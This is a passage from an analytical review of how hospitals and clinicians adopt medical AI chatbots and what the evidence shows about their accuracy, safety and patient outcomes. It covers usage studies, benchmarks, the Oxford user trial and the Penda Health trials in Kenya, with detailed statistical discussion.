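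Some endorsements are not based on any accuracy result. The Massachusetts Medical Society's *MMS Corporate Supporter* page describes OpenEvidence, a corporate partner, in much the same language as the company's own publicity. It says the service is trusted by "millions of verified healthcare professionals", although a study covering use up to June 2026 counted fewer than a million American clinicians. A doctor who sees the respected society's name next to the product may reasonably but wrongly assume that the society has tested it.

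### How 703,265 clinicians adopted a tool without a purchase

On 15 October 2026, Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published in *JAMA* the first large study of how clinicians use a service like OpenEvidence. OpenEvidence's monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. *When the answer will be there* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that the study covers 952,008 verified clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, who sent about 271 million questions. About 90% of users return from one month to the next.

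Verified clinicians can use the service for free, so its use grew without hospitals having to buy anything. In Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, Anupam Jena contrasts this growth with the slow spread of electronic health records, which American doctors widely adopted only after government regulation. Stanford Medicine (2026) says doctors often bypass the IT departments that normally choose their software.

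Published accuracy studies can hardly explain growth on this scale. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* found just 11 studies of the service, all limited in scope or confined to narrow clinical areas, and concluded that adoption had outpaced the research. The existing research also partly tests the wrong things. About a third of physicians' questions concerned treatment and management, and only 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Yet most published evaluations deal with diagnosis and exam questions, as the Swiss medical blog iamedicale points out in *OpenEvidence* (2026). Some researchers have begun to correct this. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) built their test from 620 questions that physicians had sent to the service.

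Clinicians often asked about fields other than their own. Such questions made up between 35% and 88% of the total, depending on the specialty, and emergency medicine had the highest share. A good reference tool can help most with these questions, but users are also least able to spot mistakes in the answers. Relative to their numbers, physicians within ten years of graduation used the service most. The *JAMA* study does not measure whether the answers were right or whether patients benefited. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, and iamedicale notes that the JAMA Network licenses content to the company. Those ties would matter more if the paper rated the quality of the answers, but it counts users, and only the company has the data for that.

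For *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, Bagla, Hanna and colleagues sent a survey in August 2025 to all 70 clinicians who care for inpatients in one department of a large Atlanta hospital. The hospital had not endorsed any AI tool. Of the 54 who answered, 36 used AI in their clinical work (67%, confidence interval 53% to 78%). The tool was OpenEvidence for 28 of them and ChatGPT for only four. Most used AI in fewer than a quarter of their patient encounters, typically for questions such as the rare side effects of a drug.

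The survey had no question about why users had picked their tool, but it did include one about what held back the 18 non-users. Fourteen preferred other resources, such as the research database PubMed, seven doubted the accuracy of AI, and none mentioned cost.

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 88% of respondents called validation of safety and efficacy important for bringing AI into practice, and more than 80% already used AI. Doctors can want better evidence while using what is available, and most current use is for documentation and summaries, which they can check against a conversation or a chart. Still, the figures suggest that few doctors wait for validation before they start using AI.

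### What hospitals relied on

The Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels is unusually open about how its assistant, which works inside the hospital's Epic records, went from trial to general use. Griot and colleagues describe a one-month pilot with 28 physicians from nine specialties, 64% of whom used the assistant daily. After positive feedback, the hospital opened it to all staff. Over the next five months, 1,028 people used it in 14,910 conversations, mostly to find information or to summarise and draft notes.

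Here the decision rested largely on engagement. That is relevant evidence for a tool meant to save doctors from searching through long files, because it can save time only if doctors use it, but it does not show that the summaries were complete. Engagement also fell as the tool reached more users, from an average of about 17 conversations per physician in the pilot month to about three a month among later users, although some of the later users probably joined late. The volume of feedback fell as well, so the hospital had fewer reports of errors per conversation while many more people came to depend on the tool. Griot and colleagues conclude that a hospital needs automated monitoring to make up for the reduced feedback.

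Test scores did play a part at Saint-Luc, but the hospital runs the tests itself on the model it plans to install, and a poor result can stop the release. This is much more defensible than buying the product that ranked first in someone else's study.

The survey by Richwine and colleagues suggests that in many American hospitals, the supplier of the record system narrows the choice before anyone compares chatbots. Craig Kwiatkowski, chief information officer of Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, told Healthcare IT News in *Cedars-Sinai CIO's tips to ensure genAI is fair* that if Epic or Oracle already offers a function, the hospital will typically use it where possible. Another executive, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems navigate Epic's growing AI portfolio*, preferred Epic's own tools to seeking a separate product for each problem. This preference is sensible because every extra supplier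 means another contract, another security review and another connection that can break. However, these reasons would apply equally if other suppliers had better models.

OpenAI has tried to overcome this obstacle by connecting ChatGPT to Epic. It launched ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version for institutions, in January 2026, with Cedars-Sinai and AdventHealth among the first customers. AJMC (2026) lists the selling points as central oversight, audit logs, control over patient data and a promise not to train models on what staff type. OpenAI announced on 1 September that hospitals could let ChatGPT read patients' Epic records (*Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT*, 2026). The link is easier for a cautious hospital to accept because, according to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT cannot change the record, place orders or message patients, and clinicians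 remain responsible for checking the chart.

In the announcement, OpenAI reported that physicians had assessed ChatGPT's answers across 27 uses, such as reviewing medicines and preparing for a visit, and judged 99.1% of responses safe over 4,363 ratings. OpenAI gave no comparable figure for doctors working without ChatGPT and did not describe the unsafe answers. At the same rate, a hospital whose staff asked 10,000 questions a week would get about 90 unsafe answers. How alarming that is depends on how bad those answers are and how many of them clinicians would catch.

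The hospitals talked mainly about saving time. The head of UCSF Health, which is piloting the link, spoke of reducing the hours clinicians spend piecing together complex records. The same executive also called the work exploratory and said frontline teams would help validate the tool in practice, which is more cautious than the word "partner" suggests. AdventHealth reports an 80% reduction in administrative work, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Its chief AI officer, Rob Purinton, gave the example of a ten-minute task that now takes two minutes. That is an 80% saving on one task, and a hospital planning its staffing should ask whether the overall figure was measured the same way.

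### Chatbots for a hospital's own patients

A few American health systems have gone further and given chatbots directly to patients. *Hospitals roll out chatbots* (Palmer, 2026) describes PatientGPT, which Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut began offering to tens of thousands of its patients in April 2026, and Emmie, an Epic chatbot that Sutter Health and Reid Health were testing with small groups.

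Hospitals argue that patients already turn to chatbots for health advice. OpenAI says more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health care. A hospital's own chatbot can use the patient's record and send someone with worrying symptoms to a nearby clinic or emergency department. Girish Nadkarni, the chief AI officer at Mount Sinai in New York, called this "structurally safer" than a chatbot with no such backup. Hospitals also have a commercial motive, because the chatbot steers patients towards their own services. Hartford owns a stake in K Health, which built PatientGPT.

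Nadkarni was the senior author of a study that found ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer service, missed high-risk emergencies. Jia and colleagues report that, in what appears to be the same study, the service underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of true emergencies. These results are a good reason to worry about patients relying on ChatGPT Health, but they are not evidence about PatientGPT, which could be better or worse.

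Hartford therefore needed its own evidence. In an early exercise, testers tried to make the chatbot fail and succeeded 8.5% of the time in high-risk scenarios. Adam Rodman, a physician and researcher at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told Palmer that this rate is not abnormal for a test designed to provoke failure, but is hard to interpret without knowing the scenarios, which Hartford's paper did not specify. In March, Hartford followed up with a pilot of 400 real conversations and found no apparent safety problems. "We think we passed the test," said K Health's founder, Ran Shaul.

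By the rule of three, 400 conversations without a serious failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1 in 130. In Hartford's early testing, only about a third of users asked about their own symptoms, which is where a missed emergency would occur. If the pilot was similar, it contained about 130 such conversations, which raises the upper limit for them to about 1 in 44. The pilot was still worth doing, because it involved real patients and a clinician monitored every conversation. It could have caught a frequent failure, but it was too small to support a rollout to tens of thousands of people on safety grounds alone.

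Public bodies have also been moving towards using medical AI. Stanford Medicine reported in January 2026 that Utah had begun a pilot of AI-supported prescribing. In Britain, an NHS strategy paper quoted in heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* presents chatbots as a possible "new gateway to the healthcare system", though a randomised study from the University of Oxford casts some doubt on that idea. A state or national health service can expose far more people to a mistake than a single hospital can, and is also much better placed to insist on a proper trial first.

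### The argument from existing use

There is no clear sign that a published ranking decided any of these adoptions, though committees may have read comparisons that the press releases don't mention. Doximity evidently thinks that rankings help sales, and Fortune reports that its assistant is included in paid contracts with more than 150 health systems. But a hospital that gets the assistant as part of a larger contract has not necessarily chosen it for its score. Judging by the available accounts, free access explains most of OpenEvidence's spread, engagement explains Saint-Luc's rollout, and integration and time saved explain much of the interest in ChatGPT for Healthcare.

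The best argument for adopting a tool before the evidence is complete is that staff will use one anyway. Lubell reports in *AI is moving fast. Health systems need guardrails* that health system leaders see unsanctioned "shadow AI" as a sign of real needs that approved software does not meet. If a hospital refuses every product, its clinicians will use personal accounts, possibly with patients' details, and the hospital will have no record of what they asked. Padmanabhan Premkumar, who heads Hartford's medical group, makes the same argument about patients, who he thinks are better off with a health system they trust than with "a random chatbot". Waiting also poses a practical problem, which Laurah Turner of the University of Cincinnati described to Palmer as a chicken-and-egg problem: a hospital cannot find all of a tool's failures without using it, and should not use it until it is safe.

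This argument is strong when a tool replaces something staff already do, such as looking up a side effect, and the hospital can offer a more private version. It is weaker when approval brings in new users or new uses. In the Atlanta survey, seven of the 18 clinicians who avoided AI said one reason was that the hospital had not endorsed it or built it into the record system. If the hospital had approved a tool, some of them would probably have started using it, and existing users might have relied on it more. Patients may also follow advice from a hospital-branded chatbot that they would have questioned from ChatGPT. Nadkarni warned that putting its brand on the product also raises the hospital's own risk. A hospital that uses existing use to justify a purchase should therefore find out what its staff do with AI now, and should not assume that the approved tool will be used the same way.

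## Does accuracy on test questions carry over to real users and real records?

The second premise behind buying the top-scoring chatbot is that it will do about as well with real users and records as it did on the test. Patients type whatever seems important at the time, and doctors asking about someone on the ward depend on the software to find the right part of the record. One of the few large trials to check this premise used members of the public. It also tested the third premise, that people decide better with the tool than without it.

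### 1,298 people and ten invented illnesses

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults vignettes of medical problems and asked them to respond as if they were at home with the symptoms. In one vignette, a 20-year-old student at the cinema suddenly develops a very severe headache. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered.

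Three doctors wrote the ten vignettes and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms. A participant's list counted as correct if it included at least one of those conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned the participants to four groups. Three groups had to consult a chatbot, each based on a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, the last of which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most people meant a search engine or their own knowledge. Each participant did at most two vignettes, and each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave each model every full vignette 60 times with no user involved.

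| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition came up in the user's conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer named a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chose the best course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

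People with a chatbot were significantly less likely than the control group to name a relevant condition. The control group named one in a little under half of its answers, and its odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). None of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group in choosing the right course of action. Overall, about 43% of these choices were right, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

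Choosing the right course of action probably matters more to a patient than identifying the condition, although the fall from about 95% to 34% on conditions is the most striking result. Someone who mistakes a brain haemorrhage for a migraine and still calls an ambulance will get the right care. On their own, the models chose the right course of action only 56% of the time on average, so more than four in ten users would have chosen wrongly even if they had all followed the models' advice exactly. The scoring was strict, however, and counted going to an urgent GP appointment instead of A&E as an error, just as it did staying at home.

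The transcripts help explain what went wrong. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, users began with only part of the necessary information, and they mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot was likely to say.

Users also had trouble choosing among the chatbot's suggestions. A chatbot mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Users then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

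The chatbots themselves made some of the mistakes. Two users sent very similar descriptions of bleeding around the brain, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a chatbot recommended calling part of an American phone number and then the Australian emergency number.

None of the participants was ill, and it is hard to tell which way this biases the results. A frightened patient might try harder than someone paid £2.25 to complete a survey, or might be too upset to describe the symptoms clearly. Participants could also copy from a doctor's written account of the symptoms, which real patients don't have.

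### Where the 61 points went

Raman and colleagues reanalysed the Oxford results to estimate how much each untested assumption contributed to the drop. They started with the test conditions, in which a doctor writes a complete description and the model answers once, then relaxed the assumptions one by one.

| Conditions | Named a relevant condition | Points lost | Type of assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
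| Doctor's full description, one prompt | 95% | | |
| Patient's own wording, one prompt | 83% | 12 | Task |
| Patient's own wording, several turns | 64% | 19 | Task |
| Real user gives the final answer | 34% | 30 | Outcome |

The task assumptions concern the conversation itself, so a benchmark with patients' own questions and several turns could have revealed about 31 of the 61 points. The other 30 depend on what people did after reading the chatbot's replies, which researchers can measure only by watching people make decisions.

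The individual figures depend on the order of the steps. Suppose the researchers had kept the doctors' wording but spread it over several turns, and accuracy had fallen to 80%. Conversation would then account for 15 points and patients' wording for 16, instead of 19 and 12. As Raman and colleagues point out, the total of 31 points does not depend on the order.

But the roughly equal split depends on leaving the users until last. If the researchers had begun by showing people the model's answer to the doctor's full description, and 60% had then named a relevant condition, the outcome share would be 35 points and the task share 26. The split is therefore a rough guide at best. Raman and colleagues treat it as an illustration from a single study and say the numbers may not generalise. It also concerns only the naming of conditions. For the course of action, the whole gap was about 12 points,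 and the shares could be quite different.

Replacing the users with another language model would be cheaper. Bean and colleagues tried this in 300 conversations, with one model playing the patient and consulting another. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the real people did. They were also much too consistent, choosing the right course of action either every time or never in 26 of 30 combinations of model and vignette. Their scores on conditions were unrelated to which vignettes real users found hard, and their scores on the course of action were only weakly related. A vendor that tests its chatbot only on simulated patients could easily miss the problems that real patients will have.

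Exam questions were no better at predicting how well people did with the models. The researchers picked 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, the exam set the Brussels hospital uses to screen new models. The models' scores were largely unrelated to their users' success. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while its users succeeded less than 20% of the time. A pass on MedQA is therefore weak evidence of how well patients will do with a model.

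### Tests built from hospital records

A doctor using an assistant inside the hospital's record system does not have to describe the patient from memory, so the omissions in the Oxford transcripts matter less. But the model may have trouble using a long, untidy record.

*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces MR-Bench, a test built from 1,000 hospital admissions. The admissions come from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In one task, the researchers hid part of a patient's medication list and asked the model to pick the missing part from eight options. Where possible, the wrong options included drugs known to interact badly with the right one. In the other task, the model chose which procedures the patient needed.

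GPT-5 did best, averaging 64%, with 74% on procedures and 54% on medicines. Exam scores were a poor guide to performance here too. Qwen3-8B, a small general model, scored 78% on MedQA but 44% on MR-Bench. MedGemma-4B, which Google adapted for medicine, did 17% better than the general model it was built on across a set of mostly exam-style tests, but 27% worse on MR-Bench. Some other medical models did improve on their general versions.

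These scores measure agreement with what the hospital actually prescribed or did. Another choice may have been just as good, so the scores do not mean that GPT-5 would mistreat a third of patients. Ren and colleagues also took admissions from four different periods to test whether models cope with changes in practice. A model could lose points on an old admission just for suggesting the drug preferred today.

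Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested whether models can apply guidelines as well as recall them. Their Med Evidence Bench has 1,536 items in Chinese at three levels. The first level has multiple-choice questions about what a guideline recommends. The second describes a patient and asks a specific clinical question. At the third level, the model receives a real patient's complete laboratory report, with little context, and must identify the problem itself. For example, it may have to recognize that a patient with fatty liver disease could have scarring, calculate a risk score from the blood results, and recommend the next test.

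| Level | Items | Range across ten systems (share of available points) |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | 319 | 97.5–99.7% |
| Standardised scenarios | 852 | 29.2–65.8% |
| Real laboratory reports | 365 | 18.2–44.7% |

On the laboratory reports, the systems earned an average of 77% of the points for picking out the relevant information, but only 17% for matching it to the right evidence and 16% for the recommendation.

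Part of this drop comes from the scoring, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Ticking the right option is easier than writing an answer that meets a long list of criteria. An answer had to name a source to earn the points for matching evidence, so a system could lose them while giving good advice. Two models that the researchers tested at different answer lengths also scored higher when asked for more detail. The low marks for recommendations are more worrying, because those criteria concern what should happen to the patient. However, the systems avoided about 95% of the listed critical errors, weighted by seriousness. They seem to leave out useful advice much more often than they give dangerous advice, which fits the finding in NOHARM that most errors were omissions.

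The level of the test also affected which product ranked highest. OpenEvidence ranked seventh of ten on the standardised scenarios and first on the laboratory reports. Across all ten systems, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.19, though with so few systems the true figure could be anywhere from −0.51 to 0.73. The guideline questions could hardly rank the systems, because the best and worst were at most seven questions apart. A hospital that wants help with laboratory results would therefore learn very little from even a large test of guideline knowledge.

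### Safer answers and more accurate ones

In both of these benchmarks, the researchers chose what information the model would get. In a hospital product, software chooses it and may retrieve the wrong information. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested how much this matters by putting 200 written radiology questions to 34 models under six conditions. A radiologist had labelled a wrong option as a high-risk error if acting on it could plausibly cause real harm, delay or serious mismanagement.

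The researchers also counted "dangerous overconfidence", meaning clinically risky wrong answers that a model gave consistently when they repeated the question. The last column of the table is calculated from their averages.

| What the model received with the question | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence | Share of wrong answers that were high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 45% |
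| A clinician's explanation supporting the right answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 44% |
| The same, plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 47% |
| Text from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% | 40% |
| A report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% | 47% |
| As much retrieved text as would fit | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% | 41% |

Accuracy and safety diverged less in these averages than the title suggests. Between 40% and 47% of wrong answers were high-risk in every condition, so a large gain in accuracy brought a large gain in safety. The two diverged mainly when the accuracy gain was small. The multi-step search was 2.1 points more accurate than the single search but produced slightly more high-risk errors and clearly more dangerous overconfidence. Compared with no search, it raised dangerous overconfidence in 18 of the 34 models and lowered it in 14. A vendor could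 truthfully advertise the multi-step search as more accurate, even though a hospital that upgraded from the single search would get more of the errors that are hardest to notice.

Repeating a question is therefore a limited safeguard. It can expose a chatbot that gives inconsistent answers, but many of the dangerous answers were stable, and a doctor who saw the same answer three times would have little reason to suspect it. When the models were given no extra information, their average consistency score was 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for high-risk errors.

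Choosing a different model might not help much either. The test condition explained 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, while model family explained only 8%. The errors were also concentrated in a few questions. On each of the 15 worst, between 53% and 97% of the models made a high-risk error when they had nothing to consult. A hospital could check a short list of such questions much more easily than thousands of ordinary ones.

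No buyer can get the best result in the table, because the clinician who wrote the supporting explanation already knew the answer. Wind and colleagues also used written multiple-choice questions, not scans or patient records, so the effect sizes could be quite different in a working hospital.

### The evidence that models already beat doctors

A model that scores 64% on MR-Bench might still do at least as well as doctors. Ren, Zhao and their colleagues compared models with one another, so their results cannot show whether a model is worse than the care patients get now. Other researchers have compared models with current care, and the models did well.

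In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system it announced under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Most chatbot comparisons provide the whole case at once. In this study, the system starts with a short summary and has to request each further finding from a second program that holds the full case. MAI-DxO uses several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors, suggesting and debating diagnoses and choosing which tests to order. The researchers add up the estimated cost.

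On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis 83% of the time, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. A version designed to save money still got 81% of the hard cases right.

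The comparison is fairer than the one Microsoft published in 2025. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports that the doctors in that version could not use search engines, textbooks or colleagues, and got 19.9% right. Letting doctors look things up helped, but closed only a small part of the gap. The doctors were still generalists working alone, whereas specialists or a team would usually handle cases this hard. This matters much less for the emergency cases, because a generalist often sees those patients first.

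In a smaller study of real emergency patients, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview on the charts of 76 people at a Boston emergency department (M3 Global Research). They tested it at three points between arrival and admission (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing*, 2026). The model's diagnoses were correct or nearly correct 67% of the time, against 55% for physicians (Semafor, *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses*, 2026), a difference of about nine patients. This is modest evidence that a model can diagnose more accurately than doctors from real charts, and it comes from a model released in 2024.

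These results suggest that language models can do well on more than tidy exam questions. MAI-DxO also has to gather the information it needs, a step where many of the Oxford conversations failed. If a hospital's main doubt is whether a model can reason through a difficult case, these studies should largely remove it.

These results are much weaker evidence about what happens when a real patient is in the conversation. Real patients may forget to mention a blood thinner, misunderstand a question or leave out an embarrassing symptom, whereas the program holding the case file does not. Bean and colleagues' simulated patients were probably more forgetful than that program, and they still did far better than real ones. The *New England Journal of Medicine* cases also all involve a serious or unusual illness. Most people who ask a chatbot about a headache do not have one, and a system that does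 very well on rare diseases might send too many of them for scans.

The simulation also ends with a diagnosis, so it leaves out treatment, whether a doctor would accept the system's suggestion, and whether the patient would recover sooner. The estimated savings come from the same simulation, so no hospital has saved that money.

These results may not carry over to other hospitals. The emergency cases, from another part of the MIMIC database, come from Beth Israel Deaconess, as do the MR-Bench admissions and the 76 emergency charts. A hospital in Birmingham or Nairobi has different patients, abbreviations and available tests. Microsoft has announced a study in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO themselves and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'. This should answer the objection about simulated patients, but the study will also take place at Beth Israel.

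### Would newer models close the gap?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three of their models are now well behind the best. Newer models may have solved part of the problem. A better model could notice that a user has left out something important and ask about it, which would reduce the losses from patients' wording and from conversation. It could also give one clear recommendation instead of a list in which two out of three suggestions are wrong. The Microsoft study offers some support for this. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that much of the system's diagnostic ability came from improvements in the underlying models.

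But better medical knowledge alone would not have helped the Oxford participants much in naming the right condition. The models working alone already did that about 95% of the time, so nearly all of the loss in accuracy came when people used them. The models had more room to improve in choosing a course of action, but a better model did not clearly help participants there either. GPT-4o beat Llama 3 by 16 points on this task when the models worked alone, yet people using them did about equally well. Newer products can also misjudge the course of action. In the test of ChatGPT Health mentioned earlier, the service underestimated the urgency of about half of true emergencies, and user confusion could not explain those errors.

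Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether real users will benefit. Raman and colleagues answer the objection by saying that medicine needs proper evaluation however capable the models become. That is a good reason to keep testing, but it does not show that the gap will persist. The gap has probably narrowed for the best current chatbots, though we cannot tell by how much from the 2024 figures or a benchmark score.

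A vendor that thinks its new model has solved the problem could test this fairly cheaply. The team paid 1,298 participants £2.25 each, about £3,000 in total, not counting fees and staff time, and collected all its data in under eight weeks. A hospital considering a chatbot for its patients can reasonably ask the vendor for the results of such a trial, with the current product and a control group.

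## Do patients do better when clinicians use these tools?

The volunteers in the Oxford experiment were members of the public. Clinicians should be better at describing a case and spotting a bad answer, so the premise that people decide better with the tool needs to be tested separately in clinicians. Testing the next premise, that patients' health then improves, requires following patients after the visit. Few products have been tested both ways. One is AI Consult, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o by Penda Health, a company with clinics in and around Nairobi.

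### A second opinion inside the record

Penda's 16 clinics see more than 1,000 patients a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training plus a year's internship. Clinical officers treat everything from colds to chest pain, often with no doctor to consult.

The first version of AI Consult worked only when the clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The version that Penda introduced in January 2025 runs in the background. Each time the clinician finishes typing in a main field of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends GPT-4o the record so far and a summary of the relevant guidelines. A green, yellow or red rating usually comes back within three seconds. Green means no concerns, and yellow comes with a comment that the clinician may open. Red opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge,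 but the clinician can then ignore the advice.

Early in 2025, Penda switched on the tool, AI Consult, for a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared the two groups over 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians who knew nothing about the tool rated a random sample of 5,666 records. In the seven-week main period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

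Those reductions are relative. Judging from the study's other figures, raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI Consult and 49% with it. Two raters often disagreed about whether the same record contained an error (kappa was only about 0.2). But they did not know which group a record came from, so their disagreements more likely hid part of a real difference than created a false one.

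A bigger problem is that the raters could judge only what clinicians had written down. The tool asks for missing details, and by the end of the study, notes in the AI group were typically about 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. A clinician who asked about vomiting but did not record the answer would look careless to a rater. Longer notes may therefore explain why errors in history-taking fell the most, by 32%. They less convincingly explain the fall in treatment errors, because the record lists the drugs the clinician prescribed.

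Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models grade the records. Both models' grades showed a larger fall in treatment errors (22% and 19%) than the physicians' grades did. Another language model had helped to shape the notes, and the researchers suggest that the larger fall may be an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people work towards it.

Clinicians also had to be persuaded to act on the tool's alerts. Penda ran the tool in the comparison group without showing clinicians the alerts, so it could count how often visits in each group ended with a red alert unresolved. At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups, which meant that clinicians who could see the alerts were mostly not acting on them. The rate in the AI group fell to 20% after Penda appointed enthusiastic colleagues at each clinic to coach the others and told clinicians how they ranked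 against their peers. Before the coaching, treatment errors had fallen by only 4%, and the interval ran from an 11% reduction to a 3% increase. Penda also made the software faster in that first month, so the coaching may not account for all of the improvement. Still, a hospital that only switches on similar software should not expect the main result.

When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda had this data for fewer than four in ten visits. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

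### Why 2.2% against 2.0% may still favour the tool

A more rigorous trial began four days after that study ended. It randomised 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

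The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the panel knew which group a patient was in.

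Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The odds ratio calculated from these raw counts is 1.08, but the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The odds are failures divided by non-failures, and a ratio below 1 favours the tool. Press accounts of the trial therefore point in opposite directions. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the rates of 2.2% and 2.0%, while NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures. Both correctly say that the difference was not statistically significant.

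Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but the most likely cause is an uneven mix of clinics. They randomised clinicians, who work at different clinics and see different numbers of patients. The Pipeline clinic contributed 585 patients to the control group and 90 to the AI group, while Kawangware contributed 24 and 329. If one clinic's patients are sicker, the group with more of them will have more failures regardless of the tool's effect.

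In this invented example, the tool prevents a quarter of the failures at each clinic:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with healthier patients | 40 of 4,000 (1%) | 15 of 2,000 (0.75%) |
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 90 of 3,000 (3%) |
| Both clinics together | 80 of 5,000 (1.6%) | 105 of 5,000 (2.1%) |

The tool looks harmful in the bottom row only because most of its patients came from the clinic where failures are common, an effect called Simpson's paradox. The trial's statistical model adjusts for differences between clinics and between clinicians, so the adjusted figure deserves more weight than the raw one.

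This figure is still fragile because it rests on 196 failures, or about 12 per clinic. The AI group also lost 61 patients to follow-up and the control group 29, and a few unrecorded failures among them could shift the result. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not 14 independent successes, because the model that produced them pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all clinics.

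### How many patients would settle it

Agweyu and colleagues planned a trial big enough to detect a drop in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Halving failures was a lot to expect from a tool that checks notes. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the university's announcement that many people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does.

The usual formula gives the number of patients needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. With p₁ and p₂ for the two failure rates, it is

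n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.0% takes about 2,300 patients per group. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% takes about 10,800, more than four times as many for half the effect, because the sample size calculation divides by the square of the difference. Patients of the same clinician also tend to resemble one another, so each adds less information than an unrelated patient would. The trial's plan allowed for this by multiplying the sample by 1.5. With the same adjustment, detecting the smaller fall would take more than 32,000 patients in all, over three times as many as the trial analysed.

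Measuring an effect on rarer outcomes takes far more patients. In the trial, 14 patients in the AI group (0.3%) and 17 in the control group (0.4%) were admitted to hospital or died. Detecting a real difference of that size would take about 55,000 patients per group, even before allowing for clustering. The University of Birmingham says a trial of such outcomes might need more than 100,000 patients, and Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, told NPR that an adequate trial would take about 139,000. The team decided not to extend the trial.

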